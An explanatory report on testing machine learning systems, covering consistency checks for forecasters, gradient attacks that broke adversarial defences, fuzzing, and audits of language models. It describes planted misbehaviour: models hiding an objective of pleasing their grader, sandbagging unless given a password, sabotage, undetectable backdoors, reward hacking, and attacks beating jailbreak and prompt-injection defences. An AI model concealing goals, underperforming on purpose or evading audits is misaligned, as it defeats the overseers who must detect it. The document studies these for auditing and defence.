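
Engines of similar playing strength can also differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues tuned two versions of another engine, Stockfish, to play about as well as Leela. The version that evaluates positions with a neural network changed its score by more than 0.25 after 5.1% of its recommended moves, compared with 1.6% for the version with hand-written evaluation rules. The hand-written version examines about 50 times as many positions to reach the same strength, which probably explains much of the difference.

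All these rates come from positions that nobody had selected to provoke failures. A search that evolved pawnless positions towards larger differences found up to nine times as many of the severe failures.

### Forecasts and bail decisions

The same study tested two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on questions about the future. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1. Four wordings of one question should get the same answer. Forecasts of the men's 100-metre record should never get slower from one year to the next. Finally, for two events A and B, Bayes' rule requires that

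Pr(A if B) × Pr(B) = Pr(B if A) × Pr(A),

because both sides are the probability that A and B both happen. Each violation got a score from 0 to 1, and the table shows how often the score was above 0.2.

| Check | Sets of questions | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Steady change over time | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
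| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row looks worse than it is because its scores are calculated differently. For an event and its opposite, a score above 0.2 means that the two probabilities add up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the gap between the two sides, so 0.30 on one side and 0.35 on the other is enough to exceed 0.2. GPT-3.5-turbo's first figure is partly due to simple errors, since in many of the worst cases the model had misread the word "not" or given the probability of the wrong event. Randomness explains little of the inconsistency. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo the same question four times in identical words, about 6% of the sets had a score above 0.2, compared with about 30% when the question was reworded.

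For the bail experiment, Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 real suspects and made ten variants of each, with a clearly better or worse criminal record. In 78 cases (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail to the original suspect but did not deny it when the record was made worse. The check assumes only that an extra felony should not help a suspect get bail, which almost everyone accepts even though people disagree about who should get it. Fluri and colleagues also tested a smaller model that predicts whether a court will find a human rights violation. Rewording one randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact to which the model gave most weight reversed half of its "no violation" predictions.

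A failed check proves an error only if the inputs satisfy P. The rules of chess guarantee this, but two wordings of a question may differ slightly in meaning. *LLMORPH* (2026), a paper on a tool for metamorphic testing of language models, reports about 560,000 tests on GPT-4 and two open models, with an average failure rate of 18%. In the paper's manual review of 937 of these failures, the share of false alarms ranged from zero to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

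Careful screening can lower that share. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had one language model write sets of related questions and another filter them. They then read 50 approved sets of each kind and found none faulty. The calculation behind the rule of three therefore gives 95% confidence that fewer than 6% of the approved sets of each kind were faulty.

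### A forecaster that always answers 50%

Fluri and colleagues warn that with their method, "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs!" Consistency checks can miss rare flaws, and they also can't detect wrong answers that are consistent with one another.

A forecaster that gives every event a probability of 50% passes the check on opposites, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. It passes the rewording check, because every wording gets the same answer. It also passes the check on Bayes' rule, because both sides of the equation are 0.5 × 0.5. But its answers contain no information about the future. These checks have zero probability of detecting this defect, so passing them is no reason to trust the forecaster.

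A different check immediately exposes the constant forecaster's inconsistency. If three people are competing for one job, at most one can get it, so their chances cannot add up to more than 100%. The constant forecaster gives each of them a 50% chance, which adds up to 150%.

Adding checks like this one helps, but they can never catch every bad forecast. A forecaster that gives each of the three candidates a one-third chance passes, even if one of them has already withdrawn. More generally, anyone who calculates every answer from a single probability distribution over all possible futures will pass every check based on the rules of probability, however bad the distribution is. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, which is absurd but involves no contradiction.

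### When consistency predicts accuracy

Among the forecasting models people actually build, the consistent ones may still tend to be the accurate ones, since nobody builds a model to answer 50% every time. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2025) tested this on about a dozen forecasters based on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

Paleka and colleagues measured a forecaster's inconsistency by the guaranteed profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning the same election, and will buy or sell bets at those odds. A trader can sell the forecaster a bet on each party for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if its party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, whoever wins. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a guaranteed profit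 is possible exactly when the probabilities contradict one another. Paleka and colleagues used a version in which the prices move as the trader bets, which keeps the profit finite.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table shows how strongly violations of some of their ten checks correlated with the Brier score, on questions from prediction websites and on questions written from news articles. A correlation near 1 means the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

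| Check | Website questions | News questions | Does a constant 50% pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of A, times chance of B if A, equals chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| The same for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| Chance of "A or B" equals chance of A plus chance of "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Chance of "A or B" lies within the limits set by A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |

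Going by the checks' formulas, a forecaster that always answers 50% would pass seven of the ten. The three it would fail had the highest correlations on the news questions. That makes sense, because a check that can be passed without any information about the world is unlikely to show much about how good a forecaster's information is. But the third of those three checks did poorly on the website questions, and a dozen forecasters is a small sample.

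The forecasts of a similar new model may be impossible to score until 2035. Given the 0.92 correlation, though, a model that rarely breaks the first check is probably more accurate on average than a comparable model that often does. The correlation compares whole forecasters, so it doesn't show that any single forecast is accurate, and the most accurate forecaster in a weak group may still be poor. Paleka and colleagues also point out that part of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38.

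### Models of 2025 and 2026

The percentages from 2023 describe models that have since been replaced, so they don't measure how current ones perform. It is hard to say how much has changed, because later studies used different questions and thresholds. Paleka and colleagues found that o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, failed the check on opposites for 58% of the website questions. This rate isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's 10.9%, because their threshold was about half as large. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its opposite were enough to fail.

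Yuan and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with access to web search, on 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026. For an event and its opposite, the average squared error was 0.047, equivalent to a typical gap of about 0.22 between the sum of the two probabilities and 1. For sets of three or more outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, the corresponding gap was 0.47. GPT-5.1, a much newer model than GPT-4, therefore did badly on the kind of check that a constant forecaster fails. Squaring gives extra weight to large errors, so these gaps are not directly comparable with GPT-4's mean gap of 0.10 in 2023.

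In the widest comparison, Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, a stock's recent price history and asked for the chances that its next daily return would fall in various ranges. Each model answered 14 such questions on each of 100 occasions, in separate sessions. They then measured the smallest change that would make the answers coherent, meaning free of contradictions. The probabilities from the most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, needed to change by no more than 0.2 percentage points on average, while those from the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, needed to change by about 20 points.

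Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. This supports the earlier finding on newer models, though some of them may have seen the actual stock returns in training.

Small changes to the prompt made a large difference. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the person asking mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the contradictions almost disappeared. This may help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency for most of the models it covers, since its checks compare the possible outcomes of a single event. People usually ask a forecasting model one question at a time, and when they do, the contradictions between separate answers that Fluri and colleagues found in 2023 are still common.

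### Training on the checks

Consistency checks need no answer key, so developers can generate unlimited numbers of them and train models on them. But the correlation between consistency and accuracy came from models that nobody had trained to pass the checks. Those models presumably became more consistent because they had learned the subject better, which also made them more accurate. Training on the checks rewards any change that reduces violations, and moving every forecast towards 50% would satisfy many checks. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could pass without being accurate.

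As a simple substitute for training, Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and consider both before answering. Its violations of the check on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but rewording violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and Bayes' rule violations from 58.8% to 68.6%. They called this "a small bit of evidence" that improving on one check need not help with others. The evidence is small because each rise amounts to five more sets of questions. When they repeated the experiment with more randomness in the model's answers, rewording and Bayes' rule violations fell instead.

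Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted its answers to reduce contradictions between them. The adjusted answers were more consistent on the checks the system adjusted for, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved.

Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of repairing GPT-5.1's forecasts, and two of them removed every contradiction of the kinds the study measured. One moved each set of forecasts to the nearest consistent set, which improved the Brier score by 2.8%. The other asked a language model with no special training to reconcile the forecasts, which made the score 4% worse. Because both methods passed every check, the checks could not show which one had improved the forecasts.

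Their own method did better by not relying on consistency alone. They trained a small model to revise the forecasts, giving roughly equal weight to accuracy about real outcomes, consistency and closeness to the original figures. It cut contradictions by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Training on outcomes alone can also improve consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on how events in the news had turned out, and its long-range forecasts became more consistent.

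Something much like the constant forecaster has turned up in practice. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a method for finding the first mistake in a worked solution without any human marking. Its scoring rule usually favoured the right answers, but it also favoured two useless ones: marking the first step as wrong in every solution, and marking no step as wrong in any. The researchers had to add a correction to rule these out.

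One safety concern is that consistency training may make bad behaviour consistent. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, took open models that had been deliberately trained to misbehave and applied seven methods of making a model's outputs agree with one another. These methods usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the way its work is scored, but usually increased sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a sum. Sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

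*Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a language model so that the rules it states about its own behaviour match what it does. If a model states that it refuses a certain kind of request but complies, training can remove the contradiction either by making the model refuse or by changing the stated rule to allow the request. A check that only compares the rule with the behaviour gives both results the same high score.

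## How hard the search looked

A directed search uses each result to choose the next input, so it can find flaws that random prompts or a fixed list of consistency checks would almost never hit. But it can also get stuck without anyone noticing, because a stuck search and a search of a flawless system both end without a counterexample.

### Following the gradient

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a cat, and the specification requires the label to stay the same if no pixel changes by more than 8 shades out of 256. Researchers call a counterexample to such a specification an adversarial example. To look for one, an attacker who has the network's weights calculates the loss, a number that rises as the network becomes less confident in the right label. The attacker also calculates the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each pixel, how much the loss would rise or fall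 if that pixel became slightly brighter.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe the standard attack, projected gradient descent, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. For the cat it could run like this:

1. Start from a random image within 8 shades of the photograph.
2. Calculate the gradient at that image.
3. Change every pixel by 2 shades in the direction that raises the loss.
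4. If a pixel is now more than 8 shades from its original value, move it back to the limit.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the network gives a wrong label or the attacker's budget of steps runs out.

A simplified case shows why following the gradient works so much better than making random changes. Suppose a network's score for "cat" is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, and each weight is either 1 or -1. If the attacker changes every pixel by one shade in the direction given by the gradient, the score moves by 784. If the attacker picks each direction by tossing a coin, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 28, the square root of 784. Many real networks behave roughly like a weighted sum when the changes to the input are small.

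The gradient only describes how the loss responds to very small changes in an image, so the attack can get stuck. It may reach an image where every small change lowers the loss, although a larger change would produce a wrong label. Small changes may also leave the loss the same. For example, if a defender rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the image to the network, a tiny change in a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attacker has no direction to follow. There may still be images within the limit that the network gets wrong.

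### Defences that fell to better attacks

Many published defences worked like the rounding example. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker who had the weights, but none came with a proof. Seven of them relied on making the gradient useless, which some of their designers had not intended.

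To get around the problem, Athalye and colleagues kept steps like rounding when running the network, but calculated the gradient as if those steps left the image unchanged. Where a defence changed the image randomly, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of them, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. The remaining two defences did not interfere with the gradient, and both trained the network on adversarial examples. The stronger one kept an accuracy of 47%, which was consistent with its designers' claims.

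The same paper lists signs that a gradient search is stuck. One is that the search fails even when the attacker may change the image without limit. It should always succeed then, whatever the quality of the defence, because the attacker could turn the cat into a dog. Other signs are that one big step works better than many small ones, that attackers without the weights do better than attackers with them, and that 100,000 random images include an adversarial example the gradient search missed. A tester can run all these checks without knowing whether the network is robust.

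In 2017 almost no designers had tested their defences against attacks designed specifically to break them, but by 2020 nearly all had. Tramèr and colleagues took 13 defences from recent conferences and got past every one. With most of the 13, the defended network did no better under attack than an ordinary one.

Attacking the defences required no new techniques. Designers had often tested their defence with an attack made for a different one, without adapting it. Others had set the search to maximise a quantity too weakly related to getting a wrong label, so even a perfect search could have failed. No single attack worked on all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adapting an attack to a defence.

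The 13 defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so they were not a random sample, but every defence selected was reported. An observer who began with no opinion and treated the 13 as typical would give the next such defence a 1 in 15 chance of surviving, by the formula Littlewood and Strigini used for a developer's record.

Later work has followed the same pattern. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) used a modified gradient attack to get past four defences that try to detect and reject adversarial images. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences meant to stop language models from obeying forbidden requests or hidden instructions. Most of the defences' designers had reported that attacks almost never worked, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against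 most of the 12.

The designers were generally honest when they originally reported finding no counterexample, but that result depended as much on their attacks as on their defences. The defences had plenty of flaws, and the attacks had a close to zero chance of detecting them. By Bayes' rule, the failure to find any was therefore hardly evidence of safety.

### Fuzzing and code coverage

Conventional programs rarely have a useful gradient, because their behaviour jumps when they switch from one branch of the code to another. Fuzzers instead use coverage, a record of which parts of the code each input has run. *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (2018) describes the procedure in AFL, the basis for many later fuzzers. AFL keeps a queue of inputs that run different parts of the program. It picks one, decides how many variants to make, produces each by changing some bytes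 at random, and runs the program on each variant. If a variant reaches new code, AFL adds it to the queue and later makes variants of it too.

A fuzzer usually detects a bug when the program crashes or hangs, as *EmbedFuzz* (2024) explains. The specification is therefore only that the program does neither. A program that returns a wrong answer passes unless somebody has added a check for it. Fuzzing has no built-in end point, so engineers stop when they run out of time or when the fuzzer stops reaching new code.

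Fuzzers get stuck at what *Learning Inputs in Greybox Fuzzing* (2018) calls complex checks. Suppose some code runs only if the input begins with a certain four-byte password. If the program compares one byte at a time, each correct byte takes it slightly further, and the fuzzer keeps that input to build on. Replacing one of the four bytes at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of supplying the next correct byte, so the fuzzer needs about 4,000 variants to find all four. But if the program compares the whole password in one step, the fuzzer makes no progress until all four bytes are correct, and four random bytes have a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right.

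Coverage also shows what a search has missed. *PrescientFuzz* (2024) repeats the basic principle that a fuzzer cannot detect a bug in code it has never reached. After a hundred random readings of the incubator's heater program, a coverage report would very probably list one line that had never run, the forgotten line for a reading of 3,210. A programmer who looked at it would see the mistake at once. But full coverage does not show that a program is correct. If somebody had typed 3,001 instead of 3,000 in the heater's formula, every test would run the faulty line, but the program would break the specification only for readings of 0 and 3,000.

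### Counting neurons instead of lines

Almost any input runs all of a network's code, so Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. A test covers a neuron if it pushes the neuron's output above a chosen threshold, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test covers. A standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks they examined.

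A programmer can read a line of code that no test has run and see what it does. This is harder with a neuron that no test has activated, because the network's output depends on many neurons together and one has little meaning apart from the others. A hundred neurons that can each be on or off have 2^100 possible combinations, so a handful of tests could turn on every neuron at least once while trying almost none of the combinations. An adversarial image of a cat may turn on only neurons that ordinary photographs also turn on.

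Researchers have therefore tried finer measures. As *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains, one divides the range of outputs each neuron had in training into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts outputs that fall outside that range. *TensorFuzz* (2018) treats an input as new if the network's internal state is far enough from every state the fuzzer has already recorded.

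Most studies of whether these measures predict anything useful have been discouraging. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which covered 100 networks, found that raising coverage did not make them more robust. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that searches aiming for higher neuron coverage found fewer defects and produced less natural images. The 2022 study found that coverage-guided searches were less effective than gradient attacks. However, the coverage-guided searches found some errors that remained after the researchers retrained the network on the results of those attacks, so the two kinds of search are not interchangeable.

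*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) is more positive, arguing that coverage measures are useful in some situations, especially when combined with measures that ignore the network's structure. Low coverage may well mean that a set of tests is too narrow. But to support a safety claim, a study would have to show that a search with 95% neuron coverage is likely to have found a given flaw, and no study has done so.

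### Planting flaws to see how many the search finds

Planting known flaws gives a more direct estimate of detection probability. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this for software in the early 1970s, under the name fault seeding. Suppose engineers plant 20 bugs, and testers who don't know where they are find 15 of them, along with 6 bugs that nobody planted. The estimated detection probability is 15/20, or 0.75. If real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, the program had about 6/0.75 = 8 real bugs, and about two remain.

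Mutation testing, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward introduced in 1978, automates the planting of flaws. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and counts how many fail the tests. The table shows the results for the heater program, tested with a hundred random readings.

| Change to the program | Readings that break the specification | Chance that the tester finds one |
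|---|---|---|
| 3,000 becomes 3,001 | 2 | 5% |
| 30 becomes 29 | 100 | 92% |
| "Larger of" becomes "smaller of" | 1,095 | almost 100% |
| 30 becomes 31 | None | None |

The last change doesn't count, because the changed program still meets the specification. On average, the tester has about a two in three chance of catching each of the other three changes. But the tester has only a 2.4% chance of catching the forgotten line for a reading of 3,210. An estimate from planted flaws applies only to real flaws that are about as hard to find.

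In ordinary software, small artificial changes resemble real bugs fairly well. Just and colleagues (2014) studied 357 real bugs in five programs. For 73% of them, the test that exposed the bug also exposed artificial changes that the program's other tests had missed. Another 17% had no such link, mostly because fixing them meant changing the algorithm or deleting code.

Planting a known flaw can reveal that an audit of an AI system is very weak. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit that checks whether a model scores higher on the published form of a test than it should. The researchers simulated a model with an unfair advantage of ten percentage points. With 200 questions, the audit flagged it 5% of the time on one mathematics test and 11% of the time on a science test. The audit was strict by design and almost never raised a false alarm, but someone who initially thought such an advantage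 was 50% likely should still think it nearly 49% likely after the mathematics audit found nothing.

*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) simulated an audit that looks for kinds of question on which a language model makes unusually many errors. The simulated model was wrong 40% of the time on most questions and more often on one kind, planted for the audit to find. In two of the three set-ups, its error rate on that kind had to reach about 76% before the audit confirmed the pattern in four out of five simulations.

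### Looking for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a flaw on a larger scale. They trained a language model to seek high ratings from the automated grader used in its training, even where the grader's preferences were mistaken, and to conceal this objective. Four teams of researchers then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not.

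This suggests that access matters a great deal, but only one team had restricted access, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. All four teams were also looking for the same flaw, so the result doesn't show how detection varies from one flaw to another. People can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so researchers at Anthropic built an AI agent to do the work of a team. Their July 2025 paper, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, reports that the agent found the objective in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when they ran many copies and pooled the findings. Tools for reading the model's internal states and searching its training data were essential to its success.

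Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used the same approach to compare many flaws and tools in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia in discussions of foreign policy. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding the best tool, which used a second model to write varied passages of raw text for the tested model to continue, raised that to 58%.

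Success rates varied widely around the averages. One model had a hidden bias against regulating AI, which the agent found in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 15 of 16 with the text tool. Finding nothing by chatting would therefore have been much weaker evidence that the model had no flaw than finding nothing with the text tool. Success also depended on how the model was trained. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest.

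Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. One team trained five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours they had classified one of the five correctly. They had missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging. They then had another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. The false positives also matter, because the simple form of Bayes' rule for an unsuccessful search assumes that there are none.

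The most successful of these exercises had the flaws that were easiest to find. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. One researcher, working from about 2,100 conversations that an AI agent had held with the models, classified all five correctly within two hours. Only one saboteur stood out in the agent's own summaries and scores. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations obscured it.

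Three saboteurs caught out of three is a small sample. By the same reasoning as in the rule of three, it supports a detection probability of at least 37% with 95% confidence for saboteurs that don't try to hide, since 0.37³ is about 5%.

### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

Planted flaws may be unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models before and after narrow extra training. The training left traces in their internal states, even when the models were processing unrelated text, and an AI agent could use these traces to work out what the training was about. The researchers expect ordinary training, which mixes many kinds of data and goals, to leave much fainter signals.

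They may also be unrealistically hard. Taylor and colleagues note that they trained their models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that reasoned its way to sandbagging might reveal this in the text it produces, although it might also resist detection more cleverly.

Researchers can accidentally hide a flaw by the way they plant it. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) studied 19 models with harmless planted quirks. A tool that translates a model's intermediate calculations into words was better at revealing the quirk in models that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Clumsy training had damaged some of the models, which made the tool look less effective than it would on undamaged ones.

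Sometimes a search finds nothing because the flaw is barely there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the *AuditBench* models to check that each showed its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only 7 passed, so an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other 6 has not necessarily missed much.

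These errors point in different directions, so the detection rate for planted flaws may be higher or lower than the rate for real ones. Anthropic has noted that a model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Software companies also measure the share of all known bugs that testers found before release. This measure uses real flaws but omits those nobody has found yet, which a safety claim most needs to cover.

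### Flaws that no efficient test can find

Some flaws cannot be found even with a better search. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a company that trains a classifier for a bank and secretly builds in a backdoor. Anyone with the secret key can make a slight change to a loan application and get whatever decision they want.

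One of their theorems applies to any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Computers use these signatures to check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Under that assumption, a tester who can run the classifier but not look inside it has practically no chance of finding even one input on which the backdoored version differs from the original. This holds for every efficient test, meaning roughly any test that a computer could finish in a reasonable time.

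The other results cover testers who also have the weights and the training data, but they apply only to two simple kinds of model, those that use random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. These results assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices and about finding hidden patterns in random data. Cryptographers widely believe assumptions of this kind, but nobody has proved them.

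The theorems are about a dishonest trainer who builds the flaw on purpose and keeps a key to it, so they don't show that ordinary training produces undetectable flaws. Nobody chooses a key in ordinary training, and the theorems give no reason to think that such a structure would arise by chance. Ordinary training does produce adversarial examples, but these are often easy to find with a gradient attack. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares backdoors with an AI system that behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later, but cautions that its results are only as good as the analogy.

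The theorems seriously limit what testing can show anyone who buys a model from a trainer they don't trust, and the results about weights limit proof as well. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a backdoored network can be indistinguishable from a robust one even though every input to the backdoored network has an adversarial example close by. A sound, efficient verifier could never declare the backdoored network robust. If it declared the clean network robust, its answers could be used to tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. So it would almost always have to answer "unknown" for the clean network too.

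## Proving properties of a neural network

A directed search tries inputs one at a time, however cleverly it chooses them. A verifier for neural networks reasons about a whole region of inputs at once. The task has a standard form. Given a network, a region C and a quantity h calculated from the network's outputs, the verifier must show that

h(x) > 0 for every x in C,

or find an x in C for which this is false.

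Most published proofs are about local robustness. For the photograph of a cat, C contains every image within the limit of 8 shades per pixel, and h(x) is the network's score for "cat" minus its highest score for any other label. If h(x) is above zero for every x in C, there is no adversarial example within the limit for any attack to find.

A proof of local robustness covers only one photograph and its close copies. A second photograph of the same cat, taken a moment later, will usually differ from the first by more than 8 shades in some pixel, so the proof doesn't cover it. The proof also doesn't cover the first photograph turned by a few degrees. The correct label comes from a person, and if that person mistook a fox for a cat, the verifier may prove that the network makes the same mistake on the photograph and all its close copies. A developer who proves robustness for 900 out of 1,000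 test photographs can estimate how often a new photograph would pass, but that estimate is statistical and needs the same assumptions as any other random test.

### Bounds on a very small network

Many networks consist mainly of weighted sums and ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. It is "on" in the first case and "off" in the second.

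Consider a network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and two units that each calculate ReLU(x). Its output is

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x),

which is always 0. Suppose the specification is that y stays within 0.1 of zero.

The simplest way to bound y is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each quantity separately. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because the method does not account for both units depending on the same x, just as the incubator's verifier did not account for the link between the heater and the fan.

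Splitting the region tightens the bounds. If x is between 0 and 0.5, both units lie in that range too, and y is between −0.5 and 0.5. The bounds on y are the same if x is between 0.5 and 1. One split therefore halves the error, and ten equal pieces are enough to prove the specification. But for an image with 784 pixels, cutting each pixel's range into ten makes 10^784 boxes.

Keeping each quantity as a function of x works better. Since x is never negative here, both units calculate exactly x, so y = x − x = 0 without splitting.

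This gets harder if a unit can be either on or off. Let x range from −1 to 1. ReLU(x) now has a bend at 0, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. The upper line is (x + 1)/2, which meets the ReLU at both ends of the range. The lower line is αx, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Using the upper line for one unit and the lower line for the other gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx = 1/2 + (1/2 − α)x.

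If α is 0 or 1, the right-hand side can reach 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic. If α is 1/2, x cancels and y is at most 1/2. By symmetry, y is also at least −1/2.

To do better, the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If x is 0 or more, both units are on and y = x − x = 0. If x is negative, both are off and y = 0 − 0 = 0. Together the two cases prove the specification.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, scales up these steps, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It carries straight-line bounds through the network layer by layer, which is called linear bound propagation, and adjusts slopes like α to make the final bound as tight as possible. If that isn't enough, it uses branch and bound:

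1. Calculate a lower bound on h over the region.
2. If the bound is above 0, the region is finished.
3. Otherwise, divide the region into two cases, for example by assuming that one unit is on in the first case and off in the second. Return to step 1 for each case.
4. Stop with a proof when every case is finished, with a counterexample if one turns up, or with "unknown" when time runs out.

The β in the name stands for extra numbers that let the verifier take the on-off assumptions into account when it recalculates the bounds.

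### On-off patterns and NP-completeness

For a fixed pattern of units that are on, the rest of a ReLU network is linear arithmetic, and a standard method called linear programming can quickly decide whether h ever reaches 0. The difficulty is that a network with n units has up to 2^n patterns, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

Verifiers usually avoid most of this work, because many units stay on, or stay off, throughout a small region and need no splitting. How much they avoid depends on how the network is written. One of the competition's benchmarks, Relusplitter, rewrites networks so that they calculate exactly the same function but have more units that can switch, which makes the same property harder to prove.

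Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds them quickly in every case. Here a solution is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network.

The proof turns logic puzzles called 3-SAT into networks. Each condition in a puzzle involves three yes-or-no variables, such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. With yes written as 1 and no as 0, the only choice that breaks the example condition is a = 0, b = 0, c = 1. A unit that calculates ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 for that choice and 0 for all the others. A network can add up one such unit for each condition, so the sum is 0 exactly when the choice satisfies the whole puzzle. Extra units rule out inputs between 0 and 1, and one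 hidden layer is enough to encode any puzzle. A verifier that could always quickly decide whether the sum can reach 0 could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

This result is about the worst case, and many cases are easier. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them.

### A collision-avoidance system with five inputs

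Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype used 45 small networks in place of a very large lookup table. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, which are to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or to do nothing because there is no conflict. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

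The network has only five inputs, all of them physical quantities, so engineers can write requirements for whole classes of encounters. One property requires the score for "no conflict" to stay below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower, whatever its direction and heading. A proof of this property establishes much more than a proof about images close to one photograph.

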